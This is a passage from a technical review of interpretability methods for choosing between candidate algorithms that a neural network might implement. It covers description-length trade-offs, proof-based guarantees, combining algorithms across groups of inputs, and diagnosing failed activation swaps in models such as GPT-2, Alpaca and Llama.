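The practical method, which Sun and Toneva call Congruity, compares two networks without first explaining either. It makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged, then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or the other network. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer and 1 if each is closer half the time. At a score of 1, the method treats the two networks as using the same algorithm.

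On the names task, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. Congruity can't directly break a tie between two algorithms for one network, because it compares networks without identifying their algorithms. But a researcher could build networks known to use each of the tied algorithms, then see which ones the original network resembles.

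Sun and Toneva built such networks for a different purpose, to check the method on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method separated sorting from counting much more clearly than it separated one sorting algorithm from another.

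## Measuring simplicity by description length and proof length

Counting neurons or connections couldn't break the ties in those searches, and these counts aren't in the same unit as accuracy. To choose between a short algorithm with 90 percent accuracy and a longer one with 92 percent, a researcher needs a way to convert between length and accuracy.

The minimum description length principle provides one by measuring both in bits. Imagine sending someone the results of all the tests. The message could consist of a candidate algorithm followed by a list of the tests it gets wrong, and the best candidate is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

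$$L(\text{message})=L(\text{algorithm})+L(\text{failures}\mid\text{algorithm})$$

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) applies this formula to explanations of neural networks. The first term is the complexity of the explanation, and the second is how much correction it needs to match the network.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that two candidates face the same yes-or-no tests, and that one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 92 percent. If the failures have no pattern, listing them takes about

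$$n\,\big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

bits, where n is the number of tests and p is the share of failures.

| Number of tests | Bits for failures at 90% accuracy | Bits for failures at 92% accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,690 | 4,022 | 668 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 402 | 67 |

With 10,000 tests, the more accurate candidate wins only if its description is less than 668 bits longer than its rival's, which is about 84 characters of plain text. With 1,000 tests, the margin is about 67 bits, or eight characters.

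Special cases can be judged the same way. A special case that fixes 20 of the first candidate's 1,000 failures saves about 64 bits, so it is worth adding only if it takes fewer than 64 bits to state. If the failures follow a rule, a short statement of the rule can replace a list that takes thousands of bits.

When there are more than two possible answers, the list must also include the answer the network gave. In the addition task, which has 28 possible answers, this adds at most 4.75 bits per failure. At that maximum, the margin in the example would rise from 668 bits to about 1,619.

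The formula alone doesn't rule out the trivial algorithm, which is short and never fails on its own variable, so every candidate has to account for the same results, including swaps at the intermediate steps. Gauderis and colleagues similarly require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component it covers does, within a chosen tolerance. This rules out calling a component "a mathematical function", which they point out is valid but trivial.

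### How reliable the margin is

The length of an algorithm depends on the language used to describe it. The boundary checks in the Alpaca study are very short in a language with a built-in command for "lies between", but longer in one that has to spell them out. In theory, switching between two general programming languages changes any algorithm's length by at most a fixed amount, because one can always add a program that translates between them. But that translator can easily be longer than 668 bits. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities.

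Researchers also have to decide what to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that looks for short descriptions of the weights a network uses on each input. The paper acknowledges that this is a proxy, because researchers want a short description of the computation, and the shortest description of the weights may not provide one.

The formula also treats 10,000 pairs as independent tests, even though a researcher can make them from only 100 inputs. If one candidate fails on every pair that includes any of five unusual inputs, and another fails on every pair that includes any of four, their accuracies are 90.25 and 92.16 percent, and the formula gives the second an advantage of about 645 bits. But identifying the unusual inputs takes only about 26 bits for the first candidate and 22 for the second, so the second's real advantage is about 4 bits. Real failures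 are rarely this regular, but any dependence between pairs makes the evidence weaker than it would be from the same number of independent pairs.

The margin also grows with the number of tests, which the researcher chooses. On a million pairs, two points of accuracy would be worth about 66,800 bits, so with enough tests the more accurate candidate wins almost regardless of its length. This effect matters less in sciences where data are scarce. For networks, Gauderis and colleagues prefer not to add the two terms. Since researchers have the whole network and its behavior isn't random, they can set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. The minimum is still arbitrary, but the choice is easier to see. In the example, a threshold of 90 percent favors the shorter candidate, while one of 91 percent leaves only the longer candidate.

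Computational mechanics, a theory that Méloux and colleagues discuss, sets the strictest possible threshold for predictive accuracy. Its ideal explanation is the smallest summary of a system's past that predicts the future as well as the full past would. This standard doesn't help us choose between algorithms that all fall short of that accuracy.

### Whether to charge for the alignment map

An alignment map has its own parameters. In GPT-2 small, where each layer holds 768 numbers per token, specifying a 64-dimensional subspace takes 64 × 704 = 45,056 numbers. Even at one bit each, these take more than four times as many bits as listing all 10,000 yes-or-no answers without an algorithm. Counting the whole map in the description length would therefore rule out every candidate.

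Counting no bits for the map is also unsatisfactory, because a sufficiently flexible map can store all of a candidate's predictions, as in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues. Telling the recipient to repeat the search for the map would save the bits needed to send it, but the search requires the network, and a recipient who has the network can work out the result of every swap without being told which ones fail.

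If both candidates use maps of the same class and size, the maps add about the same description length to each, which has little effect on the comparison. If one map uses 64 dimensions and the other 256, the second needs 86,016 more numbers, and ignoring them would be hard to justify.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how much it helps to prove about the network. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. According to the explanation, each network pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

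Each proof combines a computation on the network's weights that produces a minimum accuracy with a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid most of this work, and assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

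| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 0.999 |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assume the worst order | 34 million | 0.953 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 0.702 |
| Use the full explanation, but with cruder algebra | 2 million | 0.349 |

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. They also seemed to require more understanding, since they established less of the network's behavior by checking.

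The last two rows show that the guarantee also depends on how skillfully the proof is written. Both proofs have to find the lowest possible sum of two quantities that depend on the same number. The cruder proof minimizes each quantity separately, even if the minimums require different values of that number. The better proof first moves the number's average effect from one quantity to the other, which removes most of this conflict. This doubles the guarantee, although the explanation of the network is no better.

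At a fixed proof length, the guarantee was higher for networks that fit the explanation more closely. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the numbers. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the strength of this pattern accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee between networks.

Gross and colleagues identify errors without structure as a major obstacle. The attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers), and a simple approximation of the product has only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

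For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100. To rule out the worst case, a proof must show why the errors partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, understandable reason exists. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody can explain why its errors partly cancel.

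### A contest between explanations of group operations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied Alpaca, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their main task used the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which form a mathematical group because one can combine and undo them. A network with one hidden layer receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

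Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for such networks:

- In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and converts the result back into a rearrangement.
- Stander, Yu and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron treats certain sets of rearrangements, called cosets, as equivalent. A typical set contains all the rearrangements that move one particular object to one particular place. Each neuron makes the network favor answers outside its set when the right answer is outside it, and together the neurons leave only the right answer.

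Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both explanations had missed. In the simplest case, the network uses five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the objects permutes these vectors in the same way. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors. In an ideal version, the score of a possible answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one, so a single run is enough to check the ideal network on all 14,400 inputs.

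The proof program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and uses the explanation to build an idealized network. It calculates how far the right answer is ahead of the others in the idealized network, and how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealized network's. Where the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. The program checks the explanation against the weights, so a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee.

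The team trained 100 networks and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0 percent every time. The matrix explanation doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and the team couldn't get a useful guarantee from it alone either. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to check every input.

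The failed proofs helped identify networks that the new explanation didn't fit. Many of the networks without a guarantee either lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors or didn't combine the vectors in the consistent way the explanation requires. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent.

The zeros for the coset explanation are weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues say that they may have used worst-case assumptions more often than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof always involves some judgment. All the networks they examined did have both the coset pattern and the matrix pattern. The new description of how a single neuron responds to one input is equivalent to the two patterns combined. So the earlier teams' observations were compatible, although neither set was enough to explain the whole computation.

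Stander, Yu and colleagues had supported the coset algorithm with interventions such as reversing the sign of the network's internal representation of one input. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 53. These networks can't use the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has no useful cosets. Yet every intervention affected performance in the same direction as before. For example, reversing one sign reduced accuracy to zero in both cases, and reversing both signs did no harm. The interventions therefore couldn't distinguish the coset algorithm from its rivals.

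### Proofs and estimates since 2024

Gross and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had to write proofs by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that re-describes the activations of many layers using one shared list of features. The proof goes through the network layer by layer and limits the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's version:

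$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the error the layer adds. If $K_l$ were 3 in every layer, an early error could become 81 times as large after four more layers. With current crosscoders, the errors are too large for the proof to guarantee anything about a whole network, although it gives useful limits within a single layer.

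Part of the added error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the paper reduced this overlap by penalizing it during the crosscoder's training. The largest feature's average share of the total at each neuron rose from 30 to 60 percent, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as accurately as before. This should make proofs easier, but it also changes the explanation to suit the method of proof.

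Another approach is to give up worst-case guarantees, as Gross and colleagues suggested. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs. For wide networks with random weights, this takes substantially less computation than sampling. The method doesn't assume that all errors combine in the worst way, but estimating the average output of trained networks is harder. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead seeks provable guarantees for circuits that an automated search finds.

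### Is a simpler algorithm more likely to be right?

Measuring an algorithm's simplicity doesn't show why simplicity should count in its favor. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that simplicity is an "explanatory virtue", a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. They object to using a full record of a network's calculations as an explanation because the record, though perfectly accurate, is as complicated as the network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes a similar objection to an earlier analysis that described part of a network by trying every input, because the description was no shorter than the part it described.

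Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite conspiracy theories, which can account for many odd facts at once but need a lot of special reasoning to do it. Another example is whether to put the Earth or the Sun at the center of the planets' orbits. That example is less clear, because Copernicus's Sun-centered model also used epicycles (small circles added to the main orbits), and the simpler account with ellipses came later, from Kepler.

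Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity, which may rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation refers to, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. For example, a candidate that stores X+Y and a candidate that stores an entry from an arbitrary table of 100 values each have one intermediate variable, but the table takes far longer to describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how to define simplicity for interpretability is still an open question. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) handles a similar conflict between two measures by rejecting a model only if another is simpler on one measure and at least as simple on the other. This rule is cautious, but it often leaves several candidates.

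Another virtue on their list is being hard to vary. An explanation E has it if no small change would increase

$$\log(\text{accuracy of }E)-\text{complexity of }E$$

Accuracy here means the probability that E gives to the observed data. If complexity is the description length, this is the minimum description length formula with the sign reversed. The rule for special cases in the worked example therefore also tests whether an algorithm is hard to vary. But the test compares an algorithm only with slight variations of itself, so it may not decide between "X and Y first" and "Y and Z first", which could both pass.

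*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is skeptical of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler theories. It objects that people who appeal to the razor rarely define simplicity precisely, and that its relevance to decisions is unclear. It also quotes Sterkenburg, who uses learning theory to defend the razor without assuming that the truth is simple.

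One argument for preferring short algorithms is that there are fewer of them than long ones, so a short one is less likely to score well by luck. Suppose a researcher chooses an algorithm after seeing its results on 10,000 independent tests. Under a standard bound, with 95 percent confidence, the true accuracy of a 100-bit algorithm is at most about 6 percentage points below its score. For a 1,000-bit algorithm, the gap is at most about 19 points.

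This argument is weaker for neural networks than for most sciences, because researchers can run as many new swaps as they like. Once they have fixed the candidate algorithm and its alignment, they can measure its accuracy on a fresh random sample equally well whether the algorithm is short or long. The remaining reasons to prefer a simple algorithm are that people can understand it and that it may hold up better on unfamiliar inputs. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues suggest that ascribing simpler algorithms may generally lead to better predictions, even when those algorithms are less accurate. They add that calling an internal state mistaken seems to require this preference, because nothing the network does counts as an error under an algorithm that includes every error as a special case. These reasons don't show that training favors simple algorithms, so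 they support using a simple algorithm more than they support believing that the network uses it.

### Applying description length to swaps

No published study seems to rank candidates by the bits needed to state each algorithm and list its failed swaps. Pîslar and colleagues weigh interchange accuracy against the number of inputs a candidate explains, not against its description length. The framework of Gauderis and colleagues could include swaps because it lets researchers measure faithfulness on interventions. The proofs by Gross and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues concern accuracy on ordinary inputs. But Gross and colleagues note that their method works for any formally defined score, so a proof could in principle guarantee a minimum interchange accuracy.

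The Alpaca results illustrate the calculation. The candidate that checks both limits of the price range scored 0.86, and the one that checks only the lower limit scored 0.90. If there are 1,000 swaps, half for each check, recording the two-limit candidate's failures takes about 584 bits. Recording the one-limit candidate's failures on the lower check takes about 235 bits. That candidate makes no prediction for the 500 swaps of the upper check, so each of those results takes one bit if yes and no are equally common, for a total of about 735 bits.

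The two-limit candidate is therefore preferred if its description is less than about 150 bits longer, even though its score is lower. A suitable language could express the extra comparison with the upper limit in 150 bits, but specifying a second subspace among Alpaca's 4,096 activations would take more. The choice therefore depends on whether the researcher counts the alignment map as part of the description.

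## Combining algorithms to explain more inputs accurately

So far, each candidate algorithm has had to account for every input by itself. If a network handles some inputs one way and the rest another, no single candidate will fit well. A better description might use several candidates, each for some of the inputs. Pîslar and colleagues developed a method for this, building on earlier attempts to find the inputs on which one candidate fits perfectly.

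### The search for a perfect subset

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, trained Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, which was broader in one sentence than in the other, and some pairs contained "not". For example, "the children are not holding plants" implies "the children are not holding flowers", but without "not" the implication runs the other way. Their candidate algorithm stores the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentences contain "not".

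They swapped activations at one place in the network for every ordered pair of 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps. They then treated the examples as points in a graph and connected two points if the swaps between them worked in both directions. If every point in a group is connected to every other, the candidate algorithm passes every test on that group.

The largest such group they found had 98 examples, and three others had 63, 47 and 37. If coin flips had decided the connections, even one group of more than 20 would have been extremely unlikely. The 98 examples also used only 13 of the 69 narrower words in the data, so they had something in common. But this group made up less than 4 percent of the examples. Geiger and colleagues note that BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs, and their search covered only one place.

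They also required each group to include both word relations. In a group with only one relation, no swap should change the answer, so the candidate would pass even if that part of the network did nothing.

Follow-up work in 2021 ranked candidates by the size of their perfect groups. On a harder version of the task, the best candidate's group contained 383 of 1,000 examples, and its closest rival's contained 372.

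A few scattered failures can shrink a perfect group drastically. Suppose a candidate works on 99 percent of the pairs among 1,000 inputs, and the failures fall at random. The expected number of perfect groups of size k is

$$\binom{1000}{k}\,0.99^{\,k(k-1)/2}$$

which drops below 1 when k is just over 360. A candidate with an interchange accuracy of about 0.99 would therefore seem to explain little more than a third of the inputs. This is why Pîslar and colleagues let the researcher choose how many failures to allow.

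### Seven addition candidates, layer by layer

Their main test case was the addition task in GPT-2 small. For each of the seven candidates, DAS searched the activations of all six prompt tokens together. The results were stable across the three subspace sizes they tried.

Up to layer 4, the candidates that store X, Y or Z separately all scored high, so the network had apparently not started adding. By layer 11, only the trivial algorithm fit, which means the network had finished adding. In between, the scores of the other candidates changed gradually.

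In these middle layers, the candidate that stores X+Y and the one that stores Z scored higher than the others. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes Y, it can use X but not Z. The two high scores are compatible, since a network that has added X and Y but not yet Z holds both X+Y and Z.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude that each middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs. The scores alone don't establish this, because every input could instead be in the same half-finished state, which each candidate algorithm describes imperfectly.

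### How a combined algorithm works

A combined algorithm divides the inputs into groups and uses one candidate for each group. In an example from the paper, the groups depend on X:

- If X is 1 to 3, the algorithm adds X and Y first.
- If X is 4 to 6, it adds Y and Z first.
- If X is 7 to 10, it computes the whole sum at once, like the trivial algorithm.

For the input (2,5,4), it stores X+Y = 7 and leaves the other candidates' variables empty. For (5,2,4), it stores Y+Z = 6 instead.

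This gives a formula for coverage, which Pîslar and colleagues call "strength":

$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

In the example, X is 6 or less for 600 of the 1,000 inputs, so coverage is 60 percent. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm would give perfect accuracy but zero coverage.

To find the groups, Pîslar and colleagues draw one graph per candidate, with a point for each input. The connection between two inputs has weight 1 if the swaps work in both directions, 0.5 if only one works, and 0 if neither does. The average weight within a group is the candidate's interchange accuracy on that group.

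The researcher then sets an accuracy threshold. For each candidate, the method sorts the inputs by the total weight of their connections and adds them to a group in that order, as long as the group's average accuracy stays at or above the threshold. It assigns the largest group to the candidate that produced it, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs until it can't form any more groups. It assigns the rest to the trivial algorithm.

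Here is an invented example with eight inputs, a to h:

- "X and Y first" works on every pair among a, b, c and d, except that one direction fails between c and d.
- "Y and Z first" works on every pair among d, e, f and g.
- All other swaps fail.

At a threshold of 1, "X and Y first" can cover only three inputs, because it can't cover both c and d. "Y and Z first" can cover four, so it gets d, e, f and g. "X and Y first" then gets a, b and c, and h goes to the trivial algorithm. Together, the two candidates cover seven of the eight inputs, compared with three and four separately.

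At a threshold of 0.9, "X and Y first" can also take four inputs, because its average over a, b, c and d is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. The two candidates now tie, and d could go to either. Assigning an input to one candidate therefore doesn't mean the others fail on it.

### Results on addition and logic

Pîslar and colleagues applied the method to layer 7 of the addition network, with thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At the three higher thresholds, combinations generally covered more inputs than any of their parts alone. For example, combining Z with Y+Z covered more inputs than either alone, and so did combining Z with X+Z. Combining all the candidates gave the highest coverage. At 0.8, single candidates did as well as combinations.

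The other task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". Each expression has two true-or-false inputs, an AND or OR between them, and three places where a "not" can appear, which makes 64 possible inputs. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to get all of them right and considered two ways to do it:

- Direct evaluation works from the inside out. It applies the inner "nots" to X and Y, combines the results, and applies the outer "not" last.
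- De Morgan's laws move the outer "not" inside first, which turns AND into OR and OR into AND. For example, "not (not X and Y)" becomes "X or not Y".

They split these into twelve non-trivial candidates with one intermediate variable each, and analyzed layer 10, where the candidates' scores began to differ.

At a threshold of 1, no single candidate covered more than half of the inputs. Some pairs covered 75 percent, such as the candidate that stores X paired with the one that stores X after its inner "not". Two other candidates together covered 88 percent. One stores whether X has an inner "not", and the other stores X after both the inner and outer "nots", as De Morgan's laws require. Combinations also covered more inputs than single candidates at 0.95 and 0.9, but at 0.8 every candidate and combination covered all inputs.

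The 88 percent coverage is only weak evidence that the network uses De Morgan's laws. De Morgan's laws and direct evaluation are identical for the half of the inputs that have no outer "not". Replacing the De Morgan variable with its counterpart from direct evaluation lowered coverage to about 75 percent, a difference of eight inputs.

### Choosing a point on the curve

Coverage rises as the threshold falls, so each set of candidates has a curve rather than a single score. Pîslar and colleagues leave it to the researcher to choose a point on it. A reasonable way to choose is to decide how much harm a wrong prediction does. If a correct prediction is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, the value of a point on the curve is roughly

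$$\text{coverage}\times\big[\text{accuracy}-c\,(1-\text{accuracy})\big]$$

The table applies this to invented coverage figures, treating the threshold as the accuracy.

| Threshold | Coverage | Value if c = 1 | Value if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 65% | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Someone who wants a rough overview of the network might set c at 1 and choose the threshold of 0.9, while someone who plans to edit the network's answers might set c at 4 and accept lower coverage. Setting c before looking at the curve is best, because otherwise people can pick a value that favors the candidate they prefer.

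A threshold on the average also lets in inputs that don't belong. If a candidate works perfectly within 89 percent of a group and fails on every pair that involves the other 11 percent, its average is still about 0.8, and the method would count the whole group as covered.

### Coverage from a part that does nothing

Coverage also needs a baseline, because a candidate can cover many inputs even if the swapped part of the network has no effect. Suppose a researcher swaps such a part to test the candidate that stores X in the logic task. The source has a different X half of the time, and changing X changes the right answer half of the time, so the candidate predicts no change for 75 percent of swaps. All of these swaps succeed because the output never changes. The same is true of ten of the twelve non-trivial candidates, so a threshold of 0.8 is barely above their baseline of 0.75.

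A candidate can also be perfectly accurate on a group of inputs without explaining how the network handles them. If the group contains only the 32 of 64 inputs where X is true, swapping X should never change the answer, so a part of the network that does nothing passes every test. Another candidate can be assigned 16 of the remaining inputs in the same way, if its own variable is constant across them. The table compares this with the addition task, using the candidates that store X and Y in that task.

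| Result for a part that has no effect | Addition | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange accuracy | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Coverage by one candidate at a threshold of 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Coverage by two candidates at a threshold of 1 | 19% | 75% |

At perfect accuracy, the coverage of single candidates in the logic task, and the 75 percent for some combinations, are thus no higher than a part with no effect could achieve. Only the 88 percent exceeds this baseline, by eight inputs. The subspaces may still have had an effect, because the single candidates reached full coverage at 0.8, so their accuracy over all pairs must have been at least 0.8.

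The 2020 study guarded against this problem by requiring each group to include both word relations, but the method of Pîslar and colleagues does not. Reporting accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer would be a stronger safeguard. The addition results are more convincing in this respect because their baseline is so low.

Selecting inputs can also hide the difference between candidates. A search for groups of inputs on which a candidate does well could select inputs where X always equals Z, and no pair of those inputs distinguishes "X and Y first" from "Y and Z first". Counting the pairs in each group that distinguish the candidates would reveal this.

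### More groups, fewer tests

Dividing the inputs also reduces the number of swaps a combination has to get right. If the base and source are in different groups, the variable to be copied is empty on the source, so the combined algorithm makes no useful prediction. The method therefore counts only swaps within a group. In the earlier example, where the groups contain 30, 30 and 40 percent of the inputs, 66 percent of random pairs are in different groups. Another 16 percent fall within the trivial group, which leaves only 18 percent to test the non-trivial candidates.

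In the extreme case, every input would have its own group and there would be nothing left to test. Pîslar and colleagues avoid this by using a short list of candidates, but coverage itself doesn't penalize adding more groups. It also makes no distinction between a simple rule such as "X is 3 or less" and an arbitrary list of inputs.

Description length could serve as the missing penalty. Listing which of three groups each of the 64 logic inputs belongs to takes up to 101 bits, while listing the right answers to all 64 takes only 64 bits. This comparison is a little unfair to the combined algorithm, which also predicts the results of swaps. If a short rule defined the groups, describing them would take very few bits, but Pîslar and colleagues do not report what the inputs in each group have in common.

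They also don't report a test of the groups on new inputs. The method forms the groups from the results of the swaps and then measures coverage on the same swaps, so some of the advantage of combinations may come from fitting chance patterns. The logic task has 64 inputs, and DAS trained on 4,096 pairs, which is the number of ordered pairs those inputs can form. Testing on new inputs for this task would require longer expressions.

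The addition task has 1,000 inputs, enough to find a rule for the groups on some of them and test it on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) later did this on other tasks in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by training classifiers to predict an unseen input's group. They accept a group if 98 percent of its pairs work, so that a few failures don't break up a coherent group.

### Several mechanisms or one poor description

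A partition can hold up on new inputs even if the network doesn't switch between algorithms. All seven addition candidates store one of the numbers or a sum of them, but networks can add in other ways. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) reports that Nanda and colleagues found a small transformer that did addition with a remainder by turning it into rotation around a circle. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) makes a similar claim about language models in its title.

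Suppose GPT-2 did something like this, and in layer 7 the rotation was half finished for every input. Swapping the best subspace found for X+Y might then give the right answer for small numbers but one that is off by one for large numbers. The method would put small and large numbers in different groups, although the network processes them all the same way. A partition also can't represent a network that uses several mechanisms at once on the same input. Later work on retrieving names from a prompt describes this combination as a weighted mixture.

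The way Pîslar and colleagues found the alignments adds another uncertainty. They trained each candidate's subspace once, on pairs from all the inputs, and then reused it in the combinations. If the network stores X+Y for only half of the inputs, the subspace was still optimized to make swaps work on the other half, which may have made it fit the first half less well. Searching again within each group could show that a candidate fits better than it seemed to. But each new search could also fit its group by chance, so the new alignment would need to be tested on inputs left out of the search.

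Comparing neighboring layers would be another useful check. If the groups reflect how far the network has got with each input, an input in the X+Y group in layer 7 should still be there in layer 8 or have moved on to the full sum, and shouldn't go back to having X and Y stored only as separate numbers. Pîslar and colleagues report groups for just one layer per task, so we can't tell from their results whether inputs progress this way.

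## Studies of the failures: noise or a different mechanism

Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed shows where a candidate algorithm fails, but not why. A swap can fail for at least four reasons. The network may be bad at the task, the search may have found a poor alignment, the swap may produce activations that never occur in normal use, or the network may use another mechanism on those inputs. Only the last counts against the candidate, so it makes sense to check the other three first.

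| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own errors | Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly | The failures mostly disappear |
| A poor alignment | Repeat the search with a better method, leaving the network and candidate unchanged | The score rises on new inputs, but not for a deliberately false candidate |
| Abnormal activations | Measure how far the swapped activations are from normal ones, then bring them closer | The failed swaps are the abnormal ones, and they succeed once they are closer |
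| Another mechanism | Write it down as a second candidate | It predicts which wrong answers the network gives on new pairs |

### The network's own errors

The benchmark *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether researchers can change one fact a language model associates with something, such as a city's language, without changing others, such as its continent. Mueller and colleagues found that, with no internal states swapped, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 66.5 percent of the benchmark's questions correctly and Gemma-2-2B 70.5 percent. If a model doesn't know which language people speak in a city, copying its internal state for that city can't be expected to produce the right language.

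Removing the inputs that the network gets wrong solves most of this problem, but the network may still fail on the combination a swap creates. In the addition task, copying X+Y from (7,5,4) into (1,2,3) should have the same effect as giving the network (7,5,3). A researcher can run the network on (7,5,3) and check whether it answers 15. If it doesn't, the failed swap is weak evidence against the candidate.

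Removing errors also narrows the conclusion, because the candidate algorithm may not describe what the network does when it answers incorrectly. In Alpaca, the scores on wrong answers followed much the same pattern across layers as the rest, but other networks may make mistakes by using a different mechanism.

### A poor alignment

*RAVEL* scores an alignment on "Cause", the share of swaps that correctly change the intended fact, and "Iso", the share that leave the other facts unchanged. MDAS, a version of DAS, trains one subspace for both goals and usually swaps it at the last token of the name.

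In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second neural network to choose the tokens and the subspace for each pair. On facts about cities in Llama3-8B, this raised the Cause score from 55.8 to 70.8 percent and the Iso score from 77.9 to 93.9 percent. The language model was the same, so the older search seems to have caused about a third of the failures to change a fact.

This conclusion depends on the new search not inserting the answers itself. Among other precautions, Sun and colleagues hid which fact the base prompt asked about. Without this step, the search could have learned to make an effective swap only when the answer was supposed to change. They also matched tokens one to one in the final test. With one training setting, the search had scored about 94 percent by blending activations from many tokens, but it failed completely with one-to-one matching.

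The same method didn't improve the Cause score for Nobel laureates or occupations, which stayed at about 56 and 50 percent. But when Sun and colleagues trained it on all five kinds of subject together, the score for occupations rose to 75.7 percent. So one failed attempt to improve an alignment isn't enough evidence that a different mechanism causes the remaining failures.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a similar improvement on the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B. At the best layer, DAS scored 70 percent, while two methods that add non-linear functions during training each scored 79 percent. They warn that such methods can learn the variable themselves, so the gain needs further checks before it is credited to the language model.

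### Activations outside the normal range

A swap combines parts of two states, and the network may never produce that combination on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with normal states that fill a disk. If the disk has a radius of 1 and is centered at zero, (1,0) and (0,1) are both normal states. Copying the first coordinate of (1,0) into (0,1) gives (1,1), which is outside the disk. Among convex shapes, only a box whose sides line up with the coordinates avoids the problem entirely.

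Grant, who also led the counting study, and colleagues then examined three common kinds of intervention in language models, including DAS on Alpaca's price task. In each case, the altered activations were further from a sample of normal activations than a second normal sample was.

Abnormal activations can be harmless, for example if they differ from normal ones only in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. They are more of a problem when they switch on a part of the network that is normally off. In a small constructed network, any one of three units can make the answer "class A", but one of them is off for every normal input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B state turns on only that unit, so the answer changes to A as predicted, but through a mechanism the network never normally uses.

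The same problem can make a true candidate fail. In another constructed example, two activations always cancel, and the decision depends on the average of two others. Swapping one of the first two breaks the cancellation and flips the decision, so a candidate that correctly describes the network's normal behavior would fail this test. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation could have similar effects.

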